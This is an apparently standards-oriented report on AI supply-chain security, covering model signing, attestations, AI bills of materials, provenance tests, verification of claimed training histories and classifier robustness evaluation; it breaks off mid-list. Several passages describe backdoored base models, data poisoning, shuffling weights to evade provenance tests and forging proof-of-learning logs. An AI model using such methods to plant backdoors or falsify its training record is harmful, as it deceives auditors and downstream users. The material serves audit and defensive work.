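Before anyone can trace a model's ancestors, they need to be sure which model they have. Large models usually come as a folder of files, with the weights in several pieces alongside settings and the vocabulary. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for the security of shared software, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

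1. The developer's tool computes a hash of every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the developer holds, and saves the signature with the model.
3. The recipient's tool uses the matching public key to check that the manifest is the one the developer signed.
4. It recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If a file is missing or altered, verification fails.

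The private key is a weak point because developers can lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service that the tool supports, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company e-mail account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the account to a new key. The tool signs the manifest, discards the key and enters the signature in a public log, where nobody can delete it unnoticed. The account owner can search the log for signatures they did not make.

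If a website publishes a model and its hash on the same page, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. The download will match the false hash, so the recipient will not notice the change. A signature lets the recipient detect the replacement, but only if they know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can also produce a valid signature from an account whose name differs from the real developer's by one letter.

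Even a valid signature from the right developer shows only who released the file, not how they trained it. Suppose the home-networking company starts from a base model with a backdoor, fine-tunes it in good faith and signs the result. Every check will succeed, and customers will receive exactly the file the company released, including the backdoor.

### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that a named process produced a named artefact from named inputs. In-toto, a common format for attestations in the software industry, identifies the artefact by its hash and attaches a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, defines what the claim should contain for a software build, with fields for the platform that ran the build, the parameters the user supplied, and the dependencies that went into it.

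This format suits fine-tuning quite well. The home-networking company's attestation would identify the finished weights by hash, then list the training service, the learning rate and random seed, the version of the training code, and the hashes of the base model and the dataset. The company can also link several steps with another in-toto feature, which records the hashes of the files each step received and produced. If someone swapped the dataset between filtering and training, a verifier could see that the hash of the file the filtering run produced differs from the hash of the file the training run received.

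SLSA grades how hard the record is to forge. At build level 1, a record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of a developer's build steps, so that the developer can't easily make the platform sign a false record.

SLSA treats the list of dependencies as a best effort, even at level 3, the highest of its three levels. A machine learning developer would naturally list the base model and dataset as dependencies, so an attestation could meet level 3 and still leave out a dataset. A careful developer can instead enter the dataset as a user-supplied parameter, for which SLSA has stricter rules.

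Even a complete attestation depends on a trustworthy platform, and it doesn't show that the inputs were clean. With ordinary software, sceptics can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. This seldom works for training on large clusters, where small differences in the order of calculations lead to different weights. ETSI's traceability report accepts looser definitions of a reproducible training process. Under the loosest, two training runs match if their models reach the same accuracy, even if they get different questions wrong. A stricter definition compares the models' answers item by item.

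ETSI also suggests keeping such records in distributed ledgers, since an attacker might otherwise alter the name of a dataset's creator or the log of its processing. A ledger prevents later changes to entries, but it also preserves any that were false when recorded.

### Model tracking in EN 304 223

ETSI requires some of this in EN 304 223 but does not specify the techniques. Provision 5.2.1-1 requires developers, data custodians and system operators to keep an inventory of their assets, including how these depend on one another. The duty in 5.2.1-2 to track, version, authenticate and secure assets covers models as well as datasets. The audit trail under 5.1.2-3 also covers models and prompts.

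None of these provisions mentions a parent model. An assessor could reasonably read "interdependencies" in the inventory as including the base model, and perhaps the teacher of a distilled one. But a distilled model runs without its teacher, so a developer could argue that it doesn't depend on the teacher.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2, the duty to publish hashes for model components, is the easiest of the group to test. The hashes are meant to let recipients "verify the authenticity of the components", but this works only if recipients get them through a channel the attacker does not control, and the provision does not specify one. It also does not require a signature, although a developer might use one to meet the duty to authenticate assets. The standard does not name build attestations, which would at most fall under the general duty to follow secure supply-chain processes.

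Operators may use a poorly documented model, but under 5.2.3-2 they must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. They must also assess the risk, apply mitigating controls and share the justification with end-users. Developers and operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This is a sensible fallback when the model's history is missing, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor or poisoned data.

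The records need constant upkeep. In the presentation *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025), the chair of ETSI's committee on AI security, warned that verifying integrity would not be straightforward because the data is always changing. A model retrained every week needs a new hash and a new inventory entry each time.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw in a software library affects their products. Two file formats dominate. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP, has supported machine-learning models since 2023 under the name ML-BOM.

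Governments have concentrated on what the lists should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlined the idea in June 2025, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in May 2026. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, including 13 for each model and 10 for each dataset. It is voluntary, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that it is likely to change as the technology does. It adds to the elements for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners updated in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). That update leaves room for AI elements but does not replace the G7 list.

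| Information | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | Model hash value and algorithm |
| Parent model | `descendantOf` relationship | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | Lineage, within the model description |
| Training method | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` | `modelParameters`, under `approach` | Model training properties |
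| Training data | `trainedOn` relationship to a dataset | `modelParameters`, under `datasets` | Separate cluster for datasets |
| Origin of the data | `dataCollectionProcess` | `governance`, plus free description | Dataset provenance |
| Known weaknesses | `limitation` | `technicalLimitations` | Within the model description |
| Measured performance | `metric` | `performanceMetrics` | Security metrics; operational indicators |

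The formats differ most in how they record parent models. SPDX and CycloneDX can represent a parent as a separate component with its own hash, so a program can follow the links from one model to the next. The G7 list puts lineage in the model description, together with capabilities, limitations and software packages, so a company could claim to have filled in the element by writing "based on an open 7B model". But the G7 metadata includes a relationship for components that derive from one another, and a careful author could use it for models too.

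In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the home-networking model might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "router-helper",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "openbase-7b",
      "version": "1.0",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d7..."}]
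    }],
    "notes": "LoRA, rank 8, merged into the base weights"
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "approach": {"type": "supervised"},
      "datasets": [{"ref": "router-qa-2026-06"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The names are invented, and real hashes are 64 characters long. If a researcher reports a backdoor in version 1.0 of openbase-7b, the company can search its entries for that version's hash and find router-helper. But router-helper's entry does not list the language model that rewrote the web pages. That model belongs in the dataset's entry. The G7 group includes the methods used to create synthetic data under dataset provenance, and it gives models used for distillation as an example of lineage.

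Software can hardly check whether the contents of a field are true, only whether it has been filled in. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for an automatic checker based on an earlier German list, puts the details of a model's creation either in the model card or in free-form properties. A checker would have trouble telling a useful answer from a vague one. The G7 group also allows authors to enter "unknown" when, for example, they have no access to the file they would need to hash. This is better than a guess, but a bill of materials can satisfy the list and still contain little useful information. The group says that a bill of materials does not secure a supply chain unless companies connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

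Published documentation suggests that many fields would stay empty. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. Even the training section often lacks the information needed for tracing. Jewitt and colleagues could link only about a quarter of the models in their study to a named training dataset.

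### Tests for related models

When the records are missing or falsified, an investigator can look for evidence in the model itself. An owner can plant that evidence in advance. ETSI's traceability report describes watermarks, which are secret changes that an owner makes to a model to recognise it later. Some are patterns in the weights, and others are backdoors that make the model give a peculiar answer to certain inputs known only to the owner.

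According to ETSI, fine-tuning, compression and distillation can erase a model's watermark. Honest developers also use these operations to derive new models. Tools that remove backdoors can remove watermarks too, and a thief can add a second watermark and claim to own the model. ETSI expects watermarking to remain an informal way of detecting misuse, partly because infrastructure for verifying watermarks could be very expensive.

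Statistical tests need no preparation by the model's owner. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether both derive from the same random starting values. Shuffling the units within a network's layers, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour, and training from scratch doesn't favour any particular order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matches are in random order if the models are unrelated, but matched units tend to be in the same positions if one model was fine-tuned from the other.

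This yields an exact p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much agreement between unrelated models. If an investigator sets the threshold at 1%, the test will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It linked one model to its origin even after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in the original training.

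Someone trying to evade the exact test can shuffle the model's units after fine-tuning, which defeats the test without hurting performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first realigns the units. It reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. However, its error rate has no mathematical guarantee and is supported only by experiments on 141 unrelated pairs.

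Both tests need the weights, which many companies keep private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use only a model's outputs in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give a model and its suspected parent the same random fragments of text and count how often both predict the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also count how often the model agrees with each of a set of control models. They report a relationship only if the suspected parent agrees with the model significantly more often than any control does.

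With 3,000 prompts per model, the method reached a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% on two collections totalling more than 600 models. This means that 5–10% of the relationships it reported were wrong, and it missed 10–20% of the true ones. When the researchers already had a particular parent in mind, precision rose to nearly 100%. Precision also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which contained many specialised models. Two medical models may agree because they learned from similar texts, and an investigator who used only general-purpose models as controls could mistake this agreement for evidence that one model was derived from the other.

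A merged model, or one produced by a long chain of fine-tuning, may have several ancestors to find. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests whether any model in a pool of candidates is unusually close to the model under investigation. If so, the method moves the closest one to a list of probable ancestors and tests the rest again, until no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The method's guarantee holds only in the limit of very many prompts, and it can't name an ancestor missing from the pool.

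These results are good enough to justify an investigation, but probably not to settle a legal dispute without further evidence. The two output-based studies used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Distillation is even harder to trace, because Zhu and colleagues test for shared weights and so count a student as independent of its teacher if the two began from different random weights. An investigator looking for a trait that passed through generated data may therefore have no evidence except the developer's own record of which model generated it.

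## Checking a claimed training history

A developer can write a false training record as easily as a true one. A customer who reads the home-networking company's attestation has only the word of the company and its training service. An auditor could retrain the model with the declared data and code and compare the weights, but this is far too expensive to do often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Even an honest developer would probably fail the comparison, because repeated training seldom produces exactly the same weights.

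### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers usually store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training involves a huge number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum across thousands of parallel units and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the hardware.

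*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of differences between training runs. A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, and compilers make different choices for different chips. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different processors draw different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so even a rounding difference can grow.

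Careful control of seeds and parallel work makes training repeatable only on one platform with one software release. Auditors rarely have the developer's exact machines, so they have to tolerate some difference between their weights and the developer's. Some engineers think that people exaggerate the difficulty of repeating a training run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's argument that these controls turn it into a set of well-understood engineering tasks.

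### Re-running segments of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a protocol with such a tolerance, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. The developer also logs which examples went into each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.
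2. The developer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The auditor checks the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test can check this. If they came from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
4. The auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares the result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W. The segment passes if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance.

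To save time, the auditor repeats only the segments with the largest weight changes, where Jia and colleagues expected a forger's mistakes to show. At 16 bits per weight, one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so a log with a thousand checkpoints takes up 14 terabytes. The third step is difficult for the home-networking company, which can log its own fine-tuning but can't produce a log for the base model if that model's developer never kept one.

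The tolerance δ has to exceed hardware noise but stay well below the distance between two independently trained models. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a forger who has only the finished weights can pass with any fixed tolerance by taking very small steps. The forger picks a starting point and places invented checkpoints along a straight line from it to the finished weights, each much closer than δ to the next. They declare a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint whatever data the forger claims to have used.

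The attack worked on two image classifiers even when the auditor repeated every segment, and it required almost no computing. Lowering δ doesn't solve the problem, because a forger can take smaller steps, while honest developers start to fail the check. A second attack exploited the auditor's shortcut of repeating only the five largest changes in each pass through the data. The forger computed five large, genuine updates per pass and invented the rest.

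Fang and colleagues suggested making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. This defeated every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would defeat future attacks. An auditor can also choose segments at random, which at least stops a forger from knowing in advance which ones to compute honestly.

A developer that hides data can falsify its training history more easily than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. It trained the model and has genuine checkpoints, so it only has to falsify the few segments that involved the undeclared data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using these training logs to check that a developer used no data beyond a public collection, but it predicts that commercial concerns will make companies reluctant to reveal them, so even honest developers may not want to take part.

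### Training that repeats exactly

An auditor wouldn't need a tolerance if training were exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip, applies a single rounding convention and computes each random number from the seed and that number's position. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Gensyn published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay a step on one ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

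Exactly repeatable training was about five times slower than training with optimised PyTorch, the standard training software, on the same 48 GPUs. With hashing on, as in the actual run, it was almost seven times slower. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used only about a tenth as much training text as the makers of a comparable open model, and its model scores lower on benchmarks.

A mismatch in a replayed step is conclusive, but an auditor will find one only by replaying a false step. If one of the run's roughly 85,000 steps were false, an auditor who picked 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of including it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole run. But RepOps is proprietary, so the volunteers would be relying on a library from the company they are auditing.

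Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, also makes a training history harder to check, because the answers become training data and one program often generates them while another updates the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports getting two such programs to agree bit for bit, even when they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three GPU designs for a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic. An auditor could build on both results, but they are not enough to make a training run auditable.

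### Testing which data a model learned from

Choi and colleagues looked for a way to test whether a developer's checkpoints fit the declared data using less computation. In their first safeguard, the developer hashes every example before training begins, and a seed computed from these hashes fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later alters one example in the declared dataset, the seed changes and produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

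The main test relies on short-term memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and weights W, the test computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the log is true, M should jump, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the developer invented the checkpoint or never used the data, the jump is missing.

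An auditor who samples 1% of the examples can run these tests with about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, and on models from the Pythia family with up to a billion. The tests detected interpolated checkpoints like those of the forger above, logs spliced from two training runs, and false claims that certain data had been used in training.

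Undeclared additions are much harder to catch, because an auditor can't test examples they don't know about. Large additions change the weights more than usual, so the auditor can tell which segment to re-run. But the smallest addition in these experiments was 5% extra data in one segment, or about 25 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues total only 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on data that must exist before training starts.

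In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to catch small additions by recording every update as it happens. A program running alongside the training software hashes each batch of data and takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It chains these records together, so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. In their main tests, training models with up to 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer.

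If a developer adds undeclared data to n updates, the chance of repeating at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance is 92% if 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 updates, but only 3% if the developer puts them all into three, although this might weaken the attack. The recording program also runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma protect it by obscuring its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. This is a strong assumption, as cryptographers have often extracted keys from software protected in this way.

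### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the program with hardware. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and signs a report containing a hash of the program. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), current systems extend this protection from the main processor to the GPUs and encrypt the connections between them. A remote auditor checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPUs.

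The program inside the TEE could hash the training dataset while reading it, train the model, and sign a statement linking the dataset's hash to the hash of the finished weights. An auditor who had approved the program could then accept the link without seeing the data. The signed statement resembles a build attestation, except that the auditor trusts the chip makers instead of whoever runs the build platform.

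*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available TEEs are on main processors, where training a large model is often too slow to be practical. It proposes keeping the model and the random numbers inside the TEE, sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and recomputing a random sample of the results. This again leaves a small chance of missing a rare false step, but the checker is harder for the developer to tamper with.

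Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the company that runs the machines. In an audit, the developer being audited may own the machines and be able to open them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) lists spying on the memory connection among the attacks that encryption is meant to stop. In October 2025, however, academic researchers spied on this connection using equipment that cost under $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted the keys that sign the processors' reports, so a developer with the same equipment could forge those reports. An auditor who relies on a TEE therefore also needs to know who has had physical access to the server.

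### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs or requiring the auditor to repeat it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights or data without disclosing them. The proof then shows that the committed values satisfy a stated set of equations. Unlike a TEE, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the auditor to trust the machine that did the calculation.

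*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes between proofs of inference, proofs of training steps and proofs of particular properties of the training. A proof of inference shows that an answer came from a committed model. It could reassure a customer that a company is running the model the auditor examined, but it doesn't show how the company trained that model.

Proving the training itself takes much more computation, because every step involves running the model forwards, working out how to change each weight, and updating the weights. *zkDL* (2023) claimed the first such proof for deep learning, and according to Liu and Sharma it later took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier. At that rate, 85,000 steps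 would take more than two years, and Gensyn's model is far larger than that classifier.

Fine-tuning with an adapter is more realistic to verify because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof that should fail if a developer uses an unapproved example, skips an update or changes a setting. This method would suit the home-networking company's LoRA adapter, although it would not cover the base model. The guarantee holds only within a tolerance for rounding and approximation.

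Such proofs could also help answer questions that come up after training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that dataset. Auditors can later request further calculations on the hidden data and weights, so they might check whether the dataset included a page identified in a recent poisoning report. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that proofs of training reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

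Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove the finished model's loss on test texts instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. Proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations on 512 tokens of text, so a complete proof would presumably take longer.

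This verifies a test result, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. Two models trained on different data can reach the same loss, even if one has a backdoor.

### Evidence in the finished model

If the developer kept no usable log, an auditor can try membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The simplest method is to check whether the model's loss on the example is unusually low. Choi and colleagues could do something similar because they had checkpoints from just before and just after the model was trained on the example. Most of that signal is lost when the auditor has only the final model.

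Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the methods barely did better than random guessing, because the models had trained on enormous datasets in which they encountered most examples only about once. Some earlier methods had scored well because the training texts were older than the comparison texts, so the methods could succeed by telling old text from new.

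Stronger methods train many similar models with and without the example and compare their behaviour. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In realistic settings, the area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7, so given one example from the training data and one from outside it, the method would rank them correctly less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy might support a suspicion about a large collection of documents, but it's poor evidence about one page, and an auditor would have to train many models to get it.

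A developer can also dispute a finding that a model was trained on a particular example. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the kind of log that Jia and colleagues proposed, in which each step only has to be reproducible within a tolerance. The developer looks for other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, and builds a log that uses them in place of the disputed one. The log then appears to show that the model never trained on the disputed example, whether or not it did.

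Training-data attribution starts from a model's output and estimates which training examples influenced it most. Chang and colleagues scaled this up to a model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 160 billion tokens in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Their method was better than earlier ones at finding influential examples, but ordinary keyword search was still better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Attribution may help a developer investigate strange behaviour, but it can't expose a hidden dataset because it only ranks examples the investigator already has.

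### What a standard can ask for

The claims that outsiders can check are narrower than "this model came from this data", and published tests have covered fairly small models.

| Claim | Largest model tested | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed weights reach a stated loss on the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) | Timings cover only the main operations; no evidence about training |
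| A particular training step ran exactly as declared | 1.61 billion (Donaghy and colleagues) | Reproducible software throughout; access to the data and checkpoints |
| The model trained on the declared data | 1 billion (Choi and colleagues) | Auditor sees data, code and checkpoints; no reinforcement learning |
| The developer added no undeclared data | 2 billion (Liu and Sharma) | Developer can't tamper with the recorder; additions affect many updates |

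The largest openly released models have a trillion parameters or more. For models of that size, a standard can require developers to document the training data, but there is no proven test yet that the documentation is complete. Like an attestation, methods for checking a claimed training history can't show that the declared data was clean.

A standard could still require developers to preserve the evidence that an audit needs. Before training, a developer could deposit a timestamped hash of the dataset, code and settings with an outside body. It could then keep the random seeds, the order of the data and regular checkpoints, record the hardware and software versions, and let an auditor choose at random which segments of training to re-run. An assessor can check whether a developer has done each of these things, and most large developers save checkpoints anyway. EN 304 223 does not specify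 any of these items for its audit trail, so a developer could comply without keeping the records an auditor needs to re-run any part of the training.

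## Measuring the robustness of classifiers

EN 304 223 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but specifies neither a threat model nor a pass mark. A committee could fill this gap most easily for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have tested classifiers against explicit threat models for about a decade, mostly on images, and the quantity they try to measure has an exact definition.

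### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the worst change an attacker could make within a stated limit ε. For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

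The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can alter every pixel a little. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. The usual limit for small colour images is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each one up or down by up to 8.

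Nobody can try every permitted change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the number of ways to alter them within this limit has more than 3,700 digits. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy using attacks and proofs. If an attack finds a change that fools the model, the image is not robust. If the attack fails, the image may be robust or the attack may be too weak, so the share of images that survive is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Every image covered by a proof is robust, but the proof may miss other robust images, so the proven share, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound.

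certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on a classifier's robust accuracy can be tiny or very wide. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. One small network on it has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger network for which software proved 60.28% of 10,000 test images robust at 2/255 and ran out of time on another 14.33%. From the proofs alone, its robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61%. RobustBench gives no certified accuracy for its top entry, so the 73.71% robust accuracy it lists for that model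 is only an upper bound.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, uses the gradient as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.
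3. If a pixel has gone beyond ε, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, often a hundred times or more, until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. With projected gradient descent (PGD), the tester has to choose the size and number of steps, and a bad choice weakens the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers who test their own defences have little incentive to look for the settings that would break them.

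Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset, so evaluators don't have to choose them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the image and doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks changes the answer. Using several attacks matters because one can succeed on images where another fails. Croce and Hein found classifiers against which some of the four failed dramatically while at least one worked well.

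RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table shows some of its entries as of April 2026. They are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
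| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| First place (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second place (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The ordinary model misclassifies about one in twenty clean images, but AutoAttack fools it on every image. Adversarial training, the most successful remedy, uses an attack such as PGD to alter images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It has improved greatly since 2018, partly through larger networks and more data. The leading model was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its paper dates from 2024, so the record had stood for nearly two years, although few people may have been trying to beat it.

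The last three rows show that even a standardised attack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse modifies the leading model and would have ranked first under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the modification moved it to second. An adaptive attack also lowered the Neural ODE model's score by seven points. Croce and colleagues expected developers to tailor defences to AutoAttack, and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack's output suggests an overestimate. A standard that named AutoAttack as its only test would not correct these overestimates.

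### The defences of 2018

The case for adaptive attacks rests largely on a study of defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences whose inventors claimed that they held against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place.

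Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the model. A very small change to a pixel usually does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Because the rounded image still looks much like the original, the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example.

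Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed direction each time. The attackers countered this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences put the image through a long chain of calculations, which made the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large. The attackers avoided this problem by rewriting the calculation in other variables.

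Six of the seven defences fell to an accuracy of 9% or less under attacks that stayed within the limits their inventors had set. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences alone. The seventh kept 55%, though Athalye and colleagues showed that its principle offers no protection and that the attack failed only because of imperfections in practice. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47%, close to the 44.04% that RobustBench now lists for the method.

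Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without gradients does better than one that uses them;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
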